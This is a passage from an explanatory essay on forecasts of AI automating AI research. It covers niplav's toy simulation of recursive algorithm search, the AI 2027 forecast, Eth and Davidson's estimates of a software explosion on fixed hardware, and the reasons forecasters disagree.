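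Over the 2,048 rounds of a run, growth in resources alone would raise capability about eightfold. In 9 of 14 runs, capability also jumped suddenly at least once after the first round. A jump happened when the box grew large enough to include a higher peak. One jump made the system about 16 times as capable. In another run, capability rose from 11 to 79, 173 and 247 in successive rounds, then grew only slowly as resources increased.

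These jumps depend on the landscape niplav chose. niplav generated its values with an algorithm for drawing artificial mountain ranges, so good points tend to be near other good points, and almost every point has some capability. niplav thinks this is unrealistic, because most real programs would have no capability and very few would have a great deal.

If instead every point in the eight-dimensional grid scored zero except one, the system could improve only through its growing resources, because the simulation sets a minimum capability of 1. At the end of a run, its box would contain at most about 65,000 of the 43 million points, and it would almost certainly never find the good one. If the scores formed a single smooth hill, the system would climb to the top and stop. The same self-improvement rule can therefore lead to jumps, steady progress or no progress, depending on the distribution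 of good algorithms.

The landscape also guarantees that better algorithms exist nearby and sets a fixed limit on how good they can be. A commenter on the post argued that the limit may matter more than the search. If a system's current solutions are 80% as good as the best possible, even a perfect optimisation algorithm can improve them by only 25%.

The simulation also gives the system the value of every point in the box, whereas a real system would have to test each algorithm, often with a training run. In terms of the production function, niplav's system has no compute bottleneck. The model shows how recursive search could produce sudden gains, but it isn't evidence that real algorithms are arranged in a way that would produce them. niplav ran each setting only once and calls the conclusions "very haphazard".

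### Why forecasters disagree

Some forecasts of rapid progress do not depend on the full assumption. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that AI would soon automate AI research and become superintelligent. Tadepalli notes that superhuman research taste features prominently in the group's forecast. On this view, AI systems will acquire the insight that would be unnecessary if the assumption were true. Evidence that research needs taste therefore counts against the forecast only if there is also reason to think that AI systems will be slow to acquire it.

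Eth and Davidson begin their analysis at the point when AI can already do all AI research, so they do not need the sufficiency claim either. They put the probability of an explosion on fixed hardware between 30% and 60% if nobody acts to prevent it. They are mostly uncertain about r and about computation for experiments, that is, about existence, discovery and transfer.

Other people accept most of the assumption for current research but doubt that automating this research will lead to superintelligence. They point out that much of it tries to lower an error or raise a reward by recombining known techniques, building training environments and doing fairly shallow mathematics. All of this work can be scored, so agents may well take it over and quickly reach the limit of what language models can do. But if language models lack something essential to general intelligence, the search will end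 at an excellent language model, because the algorithm people wanted lies outside the space they gave the agents to search. Some of these people add that the resulting tools might help laboratories find the next approach quickly, so the delay could be short.

Toner and colleagues found that the workshop participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off below human performance in some important areas. More data may not bring these groups together, because each could explain away evidence for the other's view. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, the group expecting slower progress sees a basic limit, while the other sees poor software that somebody will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, the group expecting rapid progress sees a trend that will continue. The other thinks those tasks were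 unusually easy to specify and score, so progress on them only brings AI sooner to the tasks it can't do.

Forecasters also disagree for reasons unrelated to the assumption. Some predict when AI could replace human AI researchers, others when progress will sustain its own acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues show that the first can happen without the second. Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, but they expect hardware to keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely. AI companies can also spend their growing revenue on more chips and data, and governments can slow the companies down.

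The largest of these other disagreements is about what follows once AI can do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. Some workshop participants thought an AI system able to do AI research would obviously succeed at much else. Others expected it to need new data, or slow trial and error, in every other field. Two people could therefore agree about how fast AI will improve its own algorithms and still disagree by many years about when it will affect medicine or manufacturing.

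Toner and colleagues suggest that, as agents take over more research tasks, outsiders could track whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. If they do, people are likely to remain necessary even after agents have automated every task on today's list.
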